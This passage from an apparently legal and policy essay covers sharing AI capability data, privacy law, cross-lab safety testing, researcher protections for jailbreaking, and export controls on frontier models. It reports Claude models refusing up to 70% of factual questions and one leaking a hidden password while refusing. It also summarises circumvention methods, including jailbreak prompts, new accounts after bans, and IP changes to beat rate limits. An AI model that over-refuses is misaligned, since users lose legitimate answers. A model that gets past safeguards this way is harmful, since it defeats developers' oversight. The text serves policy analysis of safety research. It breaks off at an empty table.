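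**Behavioural patterns** are the safest to share if a company describes them generally. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and other developers could look for the same switch without knowing any user's name. But a pattern can also reveal what people asked, and the Act defines "contents" to include information about the substance or meaning of a communication. A description such as "this account keeps asking for step-by-step reasoning" may therefore count as contents even though it quotes nothing.

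A **hashed prompt** is a prompt that a hash function has turned into a fixed-length string of characters, which nobody can practically turn back into the text. The same text always produces the same string, so two companies can find out that they received an identical prompt without showing it to each other. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material.

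Short or predictable text is easy to guess, however. Suppose the utility's engineer typed "Set the pump controller PIN to 4821" and the developer shared only the hash. A recipient who suspected the wording could recover the PIN:

1. Write the sentence with the PIN 0000 and compute its hash.
2. Repeat this for every PIN up to 9999.
3. Find the hash that matches the one the developer shared.

A laptop can try 10,000 possibilities in under a second. A hashed ten-digit phone number could be any of 10 billion numbers, but a machine that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds.

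Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing. But members of the scheme need the same key for their hashes to match, so any member could still guess. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the key, compute the hashes and limit how many each company may check.

Hashing also misses distillers who change their wording. Adding one full stop produces a completely different hash, and Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. Terrorist videos are easier to match because people often repost the same file. A looser kind of hash can recognise similar texts, but it necessarily reveals more about them. CNAS treats hashed prompts as non-content data. That seems reasonable for a long prompt that nobody could guess, but a hash that lets a recipient confirm what someone typed is hard to distinguish from contents.

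### Grounds for sharing under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, including sharing it with another company, and has no separate rule for account records. It would probably not protect a DeepSeek researcher in China whose data an American company holds, but it would protect customers in Europe whose requests were mixed in with a distiller's.

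Developers would usually rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis under the GDPR. A company must have a genuine lawful interest, the sharing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and keeping networks secure as legitimate interests, so an exchange of IP addresses used by false accounts has a good chance of meeting these conditions. Sending whole conversations would usually fail the necessity test if the IP addresses were enough for the purpose. Conversations that reveal someone's health, politics or religion, as chatbot conversations often do, need a further justification.

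Routine sharing with the police is harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in gathering and sharing data to help the authorities fight crime, because that is unrelated to its business. The GDPR's preamble still allows a company to report a possible crime or a threat to public security in individual cases. A developer could report one apparent attacker on this basis, but it should not give an agency a general feed of user data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive and lists purposes, such as national security, emergencies and crime prevention, for which companies need not weigh their interests against those of users.

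The developer must also respect purpose limitation, which bars it from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. Using account records to stop abuse of the service is close to the original purpose. Sending an ordinary customer's conversation to a rival as proof of a new capability is much further from it, and the customer would not expect it. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards, so removing names would help the developer's case but would not be decisive.

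#### When coded data is still personal

Removing names may also change whether the GDPR applies to the recipient. In pseudonymised data, codes replace names, and someone keeps the key that matches them. The Court of Justice explained the legal status of such data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments after the bank collapsed. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. Some shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does.

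The Court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identifying the people that it is reasonably likely to use. But the SRB could identify them, and its duty to tell them who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the data. It should therefore have told them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

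This is of limited help to AI developers. If one developer sends another the hashed email addresses of suspicious users, the recipient can hash its own customer list and look for matches, which is the purpose of the exchange. The data is then personal for a rival that has the same customer, though it may be anonymous to a recipient with nothing to compare it with. The duty to inform users is easier to meet, because a developer can state in its privacy notice, before any danger arises, that it may share data about abuse with other AI companies and safety bodies.

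### Aggregation, redaction and reconstruction

Developers can protect people by aggregating data into totals, as Anthropic did when it published the number of exchanges per company. This protection fails when groups are small or when someone can compare successive totals. If a developer reports that 12 utilities used its model to look for flaws in June and 13 did so in July, and only one utility became a customer in July, anyone who knows the customer list can probably work out that the new customer was looking for flaws. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving out very small groups and rounding the figures. Totals also omit the evidence a sceptic would need to check, for example, whether the 24,000 accounts really belonged to distillers.

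Redaction removes names and other identifying details from a conversation while keeping its substance, so a defender can still see how an attack worked. It fails when the substance itself identifies the person. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

A single prompt can be enough to identify a user if the reader can compel the developer to search its records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators did not know the suspect's name, so they obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt. A capability report that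 quoted an equally unusual prompt would give the government the same way to find the user who wrote it.

Courts have sometimes accepted redaction as one protection among several. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the judge thought users' privacy was adequately protected because the plaintiffs would receive a small sample of the billions of logs, without identifying details and under other safeguards. Unlike those plaintiffs, a rival company that receives a capability report has no court supervising it, so the developer should at least forbid it by contract to re-identify anyone.

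The developer can often avoid using the real conversation by having its testers make the same kind of request and record the answer. This shows the capability without exposing a customer. Anthropic did something similar when it published an approximation of the distillers' prompt. A reconstruction cannot prove that the original user succeeded, but most defenders mainly need to know what the model can do.

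### Sharing with the government

Privacy advocates fear that voluntary sharing will let the government avoid getting a warrant. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain phone location data from a company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning that people do not give up their privacy just by using a phone in ordinary ways. Chat histories seem to deserve at least as much protection, since they can record what people think as well as where they go. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and generally does not stop a company from volunteering information, but the Stored Communications Act does, which is why EFF wants courts to preserve the Act's limits.

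They also worry that agencies will make heavy use of any new source. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began complying with warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. Perkins Coie adds that the Act does not itself require courts to exclude evidence obtained in breach of it, so a user whose information was disclosed unlawfully might have little protection in a criminal trial.

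Supporters of sharing reply that most of the data they want shared is not conversation. CNAS points out that distillers divide their requests among several companies, each of which sees only a fragment. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised developers to link account, payment, network and request data and to share threat intelligence with infrastructure partners, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names also has a weaker claim to privacy than an ordinary customer.

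This reply is convincing for exchanges between companies but less so for transfers to the government. An IP address is more useful to an agency than to a rival company, because the agency can often subpoena the subscriber's name from an internet provider without a judge's approval. Supporters have not shown that agencies need a continuous supply of such data. For most purposes, a developer could give agencies general patterns and reconstructed examples, and name an account only in an emergency or when the developer has documented evidence of serious abuse.

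Congress could make that division clearer. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to hand over content, notifying users, and letting courts exclude evidence obtained through certain violations. They would also update the Act's definitions to cover modern processing services. Their proposal mainly concerns compelled disclosure, so Congress would need to add a rule for data that companies volunteer. An agency that receives account data to stop an attack should have to delete it after a fixed period and should not be allowed to use it in other investigations.

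## Tests by rival companies and independent researchers

A capability report covers only what the developer tested for and chose to write down. Outsiders who test the model may find something different, but they need either the company's permission or a legal right to test without it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI allowed each other to test their models. A year earlier, independent researchers had asked the US government for a legal right to test without permission, but they did not get it.

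### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported their scores alongside those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI sent its questions to Claude through Anthropic's public API, the interface that paying software developers use. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests. This is probably what TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* means by "special API access". API access lets a tester see a model's answers but not its weights, so neither company had to reveal how it built its models. The tests left out GPT-5 because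 OpenAI had not yet released it.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the tester tried to trick the model into revealing a password contained in its hidden instructions. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the easier version. On a different prompt, Opus 4 recognised the trick and said it would not fall for it, but included the password in its explanation. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more things up.

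Anthropic tested for problems such as sycophancy, sabotage and help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The scores are a poor guide to which company's models are safer. In one set of tests, OpenAI tried prompts on Claude that its red-teamers had already found to work against other models. Claude did well, but the red-teamers had designed those prompts to exploit the other models' weaknesses. OpenAI itself warned against sweeping conclusions.

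The exercise also differed from the tests behind a capability report, because OpenAI was studying what the models tend to do under pressure and did not try to estimate real-world threats. A waterworks could not learn from the results whether Claude was able to attack its pumps. A rival could test for that ability too, but the developer in the sample case would have to give it an unreleased model, which raises the antitrust problems of any exchange that reveals a competitor's plans. Felstead lists cross-testing among the kinds of collaboration that antitrust fears may deter. Two fierce competitors nevertheless tested each other's models without an exemption, at least when those models were already on sale to anyone.

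### Terms of service and the withdrawal of access

Permission mattered because a company that tests a rival's model through an ordinary account is bound by the rival's terms. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop a rival product or train a rival model without Anthropic's express agreement. They also forbid reverse engineering.

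Shortly after the joint tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team for breaking these terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared the two companies' models in areas including coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed in part, and said OpenAI could keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

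Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cut-off was unrelated to the joint tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

The dispute shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from product development. When OpenAI compares how Claude and its own model answer a question about self-harm, it learns about both safety and a competing product. If it then trains its next model to answer more like Claude, Anthropic could rightly say that OpenAI has used Claude to build a competitor, and OpenAI could rightly say that it has made ChatGPT safer. A tester should therefore get written approval for both the test and the use of its results, especially for any training on the other model's answers.

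The approval should also say how much notice the company must give before ending access. In 2025 each company was testing the other's models, so each had a reason to treat the other fairly, and perhaps gently. An academic has no such leverage and may lose access after publishing an embarrassing result.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly thinking of piracy, and the usual example of circumvention is breaking the encryption on a film. But computer programs are also copyrighted works, so the ban can affect people who study software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, may exempt particular uses that the ban is likely to hinder.

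In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The request also covered sharing the findings and the methods of exposing bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council (an industry group), the bug bounty company HackerOne and a group of academics supported a broader version for "trustworthiness" research, which would have included attempts to make a model produce harmful answers.

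The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that researchers said they had to get around account bans, request limits, and safeguards against harmful output. They argued that they copied little or nothing and that their work was fair use. They doubted that the existing exemption for security research covered research on models that discriminate or produce abusive images. They also said that some researchers had avoided the subject for fear of liability.

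Groups representing app developers, film and music companies and the makers of DVD protection systems opposed the request. They said it was broad enough to cover any device with AI in it, including a Blu-ray player, and that Congress should decide such questions. Their strongest argument was that the researchers had not identified a lock they needed to break. The AI companies' terms of use were the obstacle to the researchers' work.

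The Office largely accepted this last point. It went through the three barriers in turn:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Office doubted that section 1201 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Opening a new account after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's | A valid login opens the system in the normal way, and most district courts do not treat misusing one as circumvention |
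| Limits on requests | Waiting longer between requests, or changing IP address | Waiting obeys the limit, and the limit does not ask for a key or password |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Jailbreak prompts, or further training of the model | Countless other prompts get through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The Office therefore recommended against the exemption, although it thought the research valuable and probably not infringing. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned a researcher who reported that its system reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and lost both without a refund, but finished the study. The Office saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. It also worried that an exemption might imply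 that similar research without one was illegal. The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, agreed with it about accounts and request limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. The agency argued that if a model's training stops it from revealing its hidden instructions, a prompt that extracts them circumvents a technological measure. OpenAI's password tests on Claude resembled this, but OpenAI had written the hidden instructions itself and Anthropic had agreed to the tests. Neither would be true for an uninvited researcher who extracted a company's own instructions. The Office's view seems closer to how the statute works, since prompting a program to reveal something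 is not much like decrypting it, but the agency's argument is reasonable enough that a company's lawyer could make it in court.

The researchers lost the petition, but the explanation helped them. The Copyright Office, which has expertise in section 1201, wrote that ordinary jailbreaking probably does not violate it. Courts need not agree, and the Office considered only models that companies run on their own servers. Decrypting the software on a pump controller to test the AI inside it, by contrast, would be a standard case of circumvention, though the existing exemption for good-faith security research could protect an engineer who had lawfully acquired the controller and was looking for a security flaw.

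The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review of exemptions to section 1201. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which has met serious opposition. The AI exemption was never granted, so its supporters could not seek renewal and had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the new petitions into ten classes but gives only repair as a subject, so it is unclear whether AI researchers have petitioned again. Supporters' first comments on all ten classes are due on 7 December. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need an actual example of research that somebody abandoned because of section 1201, since supporters gave none in 2024.

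### Computer-access law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it lets victims sue in some cases. For years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of use could violate the act, which would have made many ordinary users criminals.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the phrase covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people with a bad reason for looking at information they are allowed to see. It left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical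 barrier can.

A researcher with a valid account who asks a chatbot a forbidden question therefore has a good defence, but one who opens a new account after a ban is at greater legal risk. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the Act when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. Opening a new account after a ban probably isn't circumvention under section 1201, in the Copyright Office's view, but it may be unauthorized access under the Act. A rival that kept testing a model through borrowed accounts after the developer had cut it off would face the same risk.

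In 2022 the Justice Department offered some reassurance by adopting a policy that federal prosecutors should decline cases where the evidence shows only good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. An independent engineer who used a test controller to reproduce the flaws described in the sample report would fit this definition well. Someone who tested whether a chatbot discriminates, or whether it would explain nerve agents, might not fit it, because it is unclear whether a bad answer is a "security flaw".

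The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. It gives researchers no enforceable rights and does not bind state prosecutors or companies. A company could still sue for breach of contract, as X did after the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected posts from its platform and published critical reports. A federal judge in California dismissed that suit in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay lawyers to defend itself.

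### A university that receives the sample report

Suppose the developer in the sample case wants a professor of control engineering to check its results before release. The developer will supply the report and access to the model, so the professor doesn't need to break into anything. The legal difficulty is instead what the professor may do with the findings.

The developer will want a confidentiality agreement to protect its trade secrets. The agreement should specify which information is secret, who in the laboratory may read it and how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. The developer may also ask to approve anything the professor publishes, which universities are right to resist. In 1987 the drug company Boots hired Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions. Dong found that they worked equally well,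 but her contract required the company's written consent to publish. After Boots threatened to sue, she withdrew a paper that a leading medical journal had already accepted, and it did not appear until 1997.

A right to review a paper is much safer than a right to veto it. Universities commonly give a sponsor a month or two to point out confidential information and then publish without it. For the sample report, the developer could also ask the professor to wait while the makers of the control software fix the flaws in it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days for a fix. Industrial systems can take longer to patch, so the agreement might allow an extension for named flaws while letting the professor publish the general conclusions, including that the developer's own tests were wrong. Another reason to keep limits on publication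 narrow is that they can bring university research under export rules.

Developers already give selected outsiders this kind of access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes supplying early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and letting several organisations read the model's reasoning directly. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain the testers' data, which helps when a tester's methods are sensitive. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would act against human intentions. They published it with an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. A professor could review the sample report in the same way. Readers would learn more if the reviewer saw both the full and the public version and could say whether the redactions had changed the overall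 impression.

#### Public records laws

If the professor works at a state university, a journalist or a competitor might request the report under the state's public records law. Federal FOIA does not apply to state universities, and a promise of confidentiality usually cannot exempt the report from disclosure unless state law already does. SB 53's exemption would not cover the professor's copy, because it is not a report made under that Act.

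States differ widely in how they treat research. Virginia exempts unpublished research information "of a proprietary nature", and in 2014 its supreme court relied on that exemption to let the University of Virginia withhold climate scientist Michael Mann's emails. California has a general exemption for records whose secrecy clearly serves the public better than disclosure. In 2013 a California appeals court applied it to researchers' correspondence about a study of egg farming, because disclosure could discourage frank discussion among scientists. The case for secrecy seems stronger for a list of unpatched flaws in waterworks software than for the records in either ruling. Many states also exempt trade secrets or details of infrastructure security.

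The developer should check the relevant state's law before sending anything. It can reduce the risk by letting the professor read the report on the company's system without keeping a copy, though some state laws also cover records that a public employee used but never possessed. Private universities avoid most of this problem because these laws generally don't apply to them.

#### Ethics review

Most tests of a model need no ethics approval, because a model is not a human subject. That changes when researchers measure whether a model makes people more capable. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students attempt tasks related to making a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. A professor testing whether the sample model helped novices attack a simulated plant would have to run a similar experiment.

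For federally funded research, US rules require an institutional review board to approve such a study unless an exemption applies, and many universities apply the rules to all their research. The board checks that participants consent and that the risks to them are reasonable. If the developer has left the names in the engineer's session, the board may also have to consider this, because research on identifiable private information can count as research on people even if the researchers never meet them.

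Ethics review does little to protect the public from dangerous research results. Under federal rules, review boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board could approve an experiment that treats its participants well but produces instructions for attacking water systems. Someone else with relevant expertise and permission to read the confidential material has to decide whether the results are too dangerous to publish.

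### Proposals for a researcher safe harbor

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who test AI systems uninvited. A safe harbor is a rule that shields defined conduct from liability if stated conditions are met. For the legal protection, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow normal rules for disclosing what they find. For the technical protection, companies would promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would let an independent body, such as a university, help decide who qualifies.

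The technical half is important because a company that can close a researcher's account in a minute rarely needs to sue. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that, by the proposal's own account, legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. The company's promise would also protect researchers more broadly than an exemption from one statute. If the company authorizes a test, the researcher's access is not unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and does not breach the company's terms. The promise binds only the company, so the utility could still complain if a researcher tried the attack on its real pumps.

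In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed coordinated flaw disclosure. Researchers would report problems on a standard form, companies would accept reports about a model's behaviour as well as ordinary security bugs, and a central body would pass each report to every developer it might affect. The central body would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who finds one now has to contact each company separately, under different rules, and may break a company's terms by checking whether its model has the same flaw.

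Developers have reasonable objections. A jailbreak looks the same whether it comes from a student or a criminal, so a safe harbor open to anyone who claims to be doing research would be easy to abuse. The Copyright Office added that heavy testing on servers researchers have no right to use costs the company money and could affect its ability to offer free or cheap services. Published attacks can help criminals before the company has a fix. A company's permission also cannot make every test legal. US law has no general research exception for producing sexual images of children, so a tester who got a model to generate them could be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can generate such images.

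Most of these objections are reasons to set conditions on testing. Researchers could register in advance, work from identified accounts with a limit on volume, and report a dangerous finding privately before publishing. An outside body could hear appeals from researchers a company rejects. These conditions would exclude researchers who need to test a model as ordinary anonymous customers, to check that the company isn't treating known testers differently. No version of the proposal fully solves this problem, because the anonymity that makes the test realistic also hides who is running it.

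AI companies differ in how much legal protection they offer outside researchers. Of seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared in 2024, several promised not to sue people who found conventional security flaws. Only OpenAI and Cohere extended some protection to academic research on model safety, and the scope of both promises was unclear. Also in 2024, Anthropic began paying invited testers for jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards across many subjects. OpenAI opened a similar programme for biological risks in 2025, but required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard safe harbor terms for AI research, which protect researchers only when they test the systems of companies that adopt the terms.

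A bounty programme can help a company fix its model, but it is a weak substitute for a safe harbor because the company chooses the subject, the testers and usually the date of publication. A researcher who suspects a danger outside the programme is covered only by the ordinary terms of service. A developer that wanted independent warnings about control software would have to name that subject in its policy, promise not to close good-faith testers' accounts, and let them publish after a fixed delay even if it disliked the result.

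## Sharing capability information with foreign governments

The control software in the sample report runs pumps in Manchester and Rotterdam as well as in American towns, so the developer has reason to warn foreign governments. Those governments have their own secrecy and privacy laws, and the American government may object to the disclosure. In 2026 it acted at least twice to limit foreigners' access to new models, first with export controls on two Anthropic models and later with an informal request to Anthropic and OpenAI.

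### Who got access to Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It found that the model was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI published the evaluation, so other governments could read about the danger, but they could not test the model themselves.

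Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access to Mythos. The Next Web reports that they had learned the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, while no European institution could see the findings. Much of their complaint was about access to the findings rather than the model. A central bank mainly needs to know which flaws affect its payment systems, and Anthropic could have told it that without giving it Mythos.

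Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model after meeting the European Commission on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks over the terms. Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. ENISA already had access to two OpenAI models. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

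Other foreign organisations joined through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the programme grew in June from roughly 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. Business Today (2026) names NATO among the organisations with access. A government could learn about flaws from a participating power company in its own country, if the programme's terms allowed the company to share them.

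Britain then lost its early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although it did give comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had already finished testing that model or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

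The administration has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). None of these reports identifies a law that would have forced the companies to comply, though a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may comply anyway.

### The 18 days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign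 employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds:

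- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
- a regulation requiring a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item.

The second ground was much narrower than the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

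A more basic difficulty is that a customer who types a question into Fable never receives a copy of it. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

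Commerce's best reply would be that distillation can eventually make access to a model equivalent to taking the technology. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules on foreigners inside the United States do not cover a finished program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct its source code. The comparison seems right for ordinary customers, but an account that sends millions of questions is a harder case.

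What prompted the letter should worry developers more than the letter's legal theory. Amazon researchers wrote a report on a way they had found around Fable's safeguards, and the government acted after learning of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Whichever is right, a document much like a capability report contributed to the removal of two models from the market within days, and the next company with a similar finding will remember that when deciding whether to share it.

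On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to some models and telling them about significant jailbreaks. According to Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, the commerce secretary warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change".

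Foreign partners did not all regain access to Mythos at once. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over wider access for them. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that in August CNBC's sources said new partners for restricted models needed official approval, though the White House called participation voluntary.

No court seems to have ruled on whether the June letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but a court may find little left to decide now that the controls are no longer in force.

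### When technical information needs an export licence

The June letter covered the models themselves, so it probably would not have stopped Anthropic from sending AISI a written account of its test results. Whether such an account needs a licence depends on the ordinary export rules. The main ones are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology" as well as goods and software. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a set of instructions. A developer would work through four questions:

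1. Do the regulations apply to the information? Published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside them.
2. Does the government control it? It may appear on the Commerce Control List, or a broader rule or an "is informed" letter may cover it because of who will receive it and why.
3. Is the developer exporting it? Emailing it to London is an export, and so is revealing it to certain foreigners in California.
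4. Does that destination require a licence? Close allies often don't, and exceptions cover many other transfers.

Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to the country of their latest citizenship or permanent residency, because they can take the knowledge home. The rule exempts refugees and permanent residents of the United States. A developer therefore exports controlled instructions for an attack to Canada if a Canadian employee on a work visa reads them, and to Britain if a British official on secondment to CAISI does. The rule applies only if the person actually learns the technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough.

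The exception for published information covers unclassified material that anyone may obtain and pass on, such as a paper in a library or on an open website. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on it because people could use Fable so widely. That argument seems weak because subscribers could buy only Fable's answers, not a copy of Fable.

Fundamental research means scientific, engineering or mathematical research whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and which the researchers are free to publish. The exclusion covers the results but not controlled information that a company supplies to start the research. A professor who checks the sample report can let the developer look for its confidential information before publication without losing the exclusion, but would probably lose it by giving the developer a veto over publication. It is less clear whether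 the exclusion still applies if publication is delayed so that software makers can fix the flaws, because the regulations do not list this among the permitted reasons for delay.

Both exceptions are designed for openly shared information, so they are of little use for a document meant for a few trusted readers. The developer could avoid export control by posting the flaws online, but that would make them available to any attacker.

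The parts of the sample report, and the further help that a foreign tester might ask for, come out differently:

| What the developer sends | Is it controlled? | Licence for Britain or an EU country |
|---|---|---|
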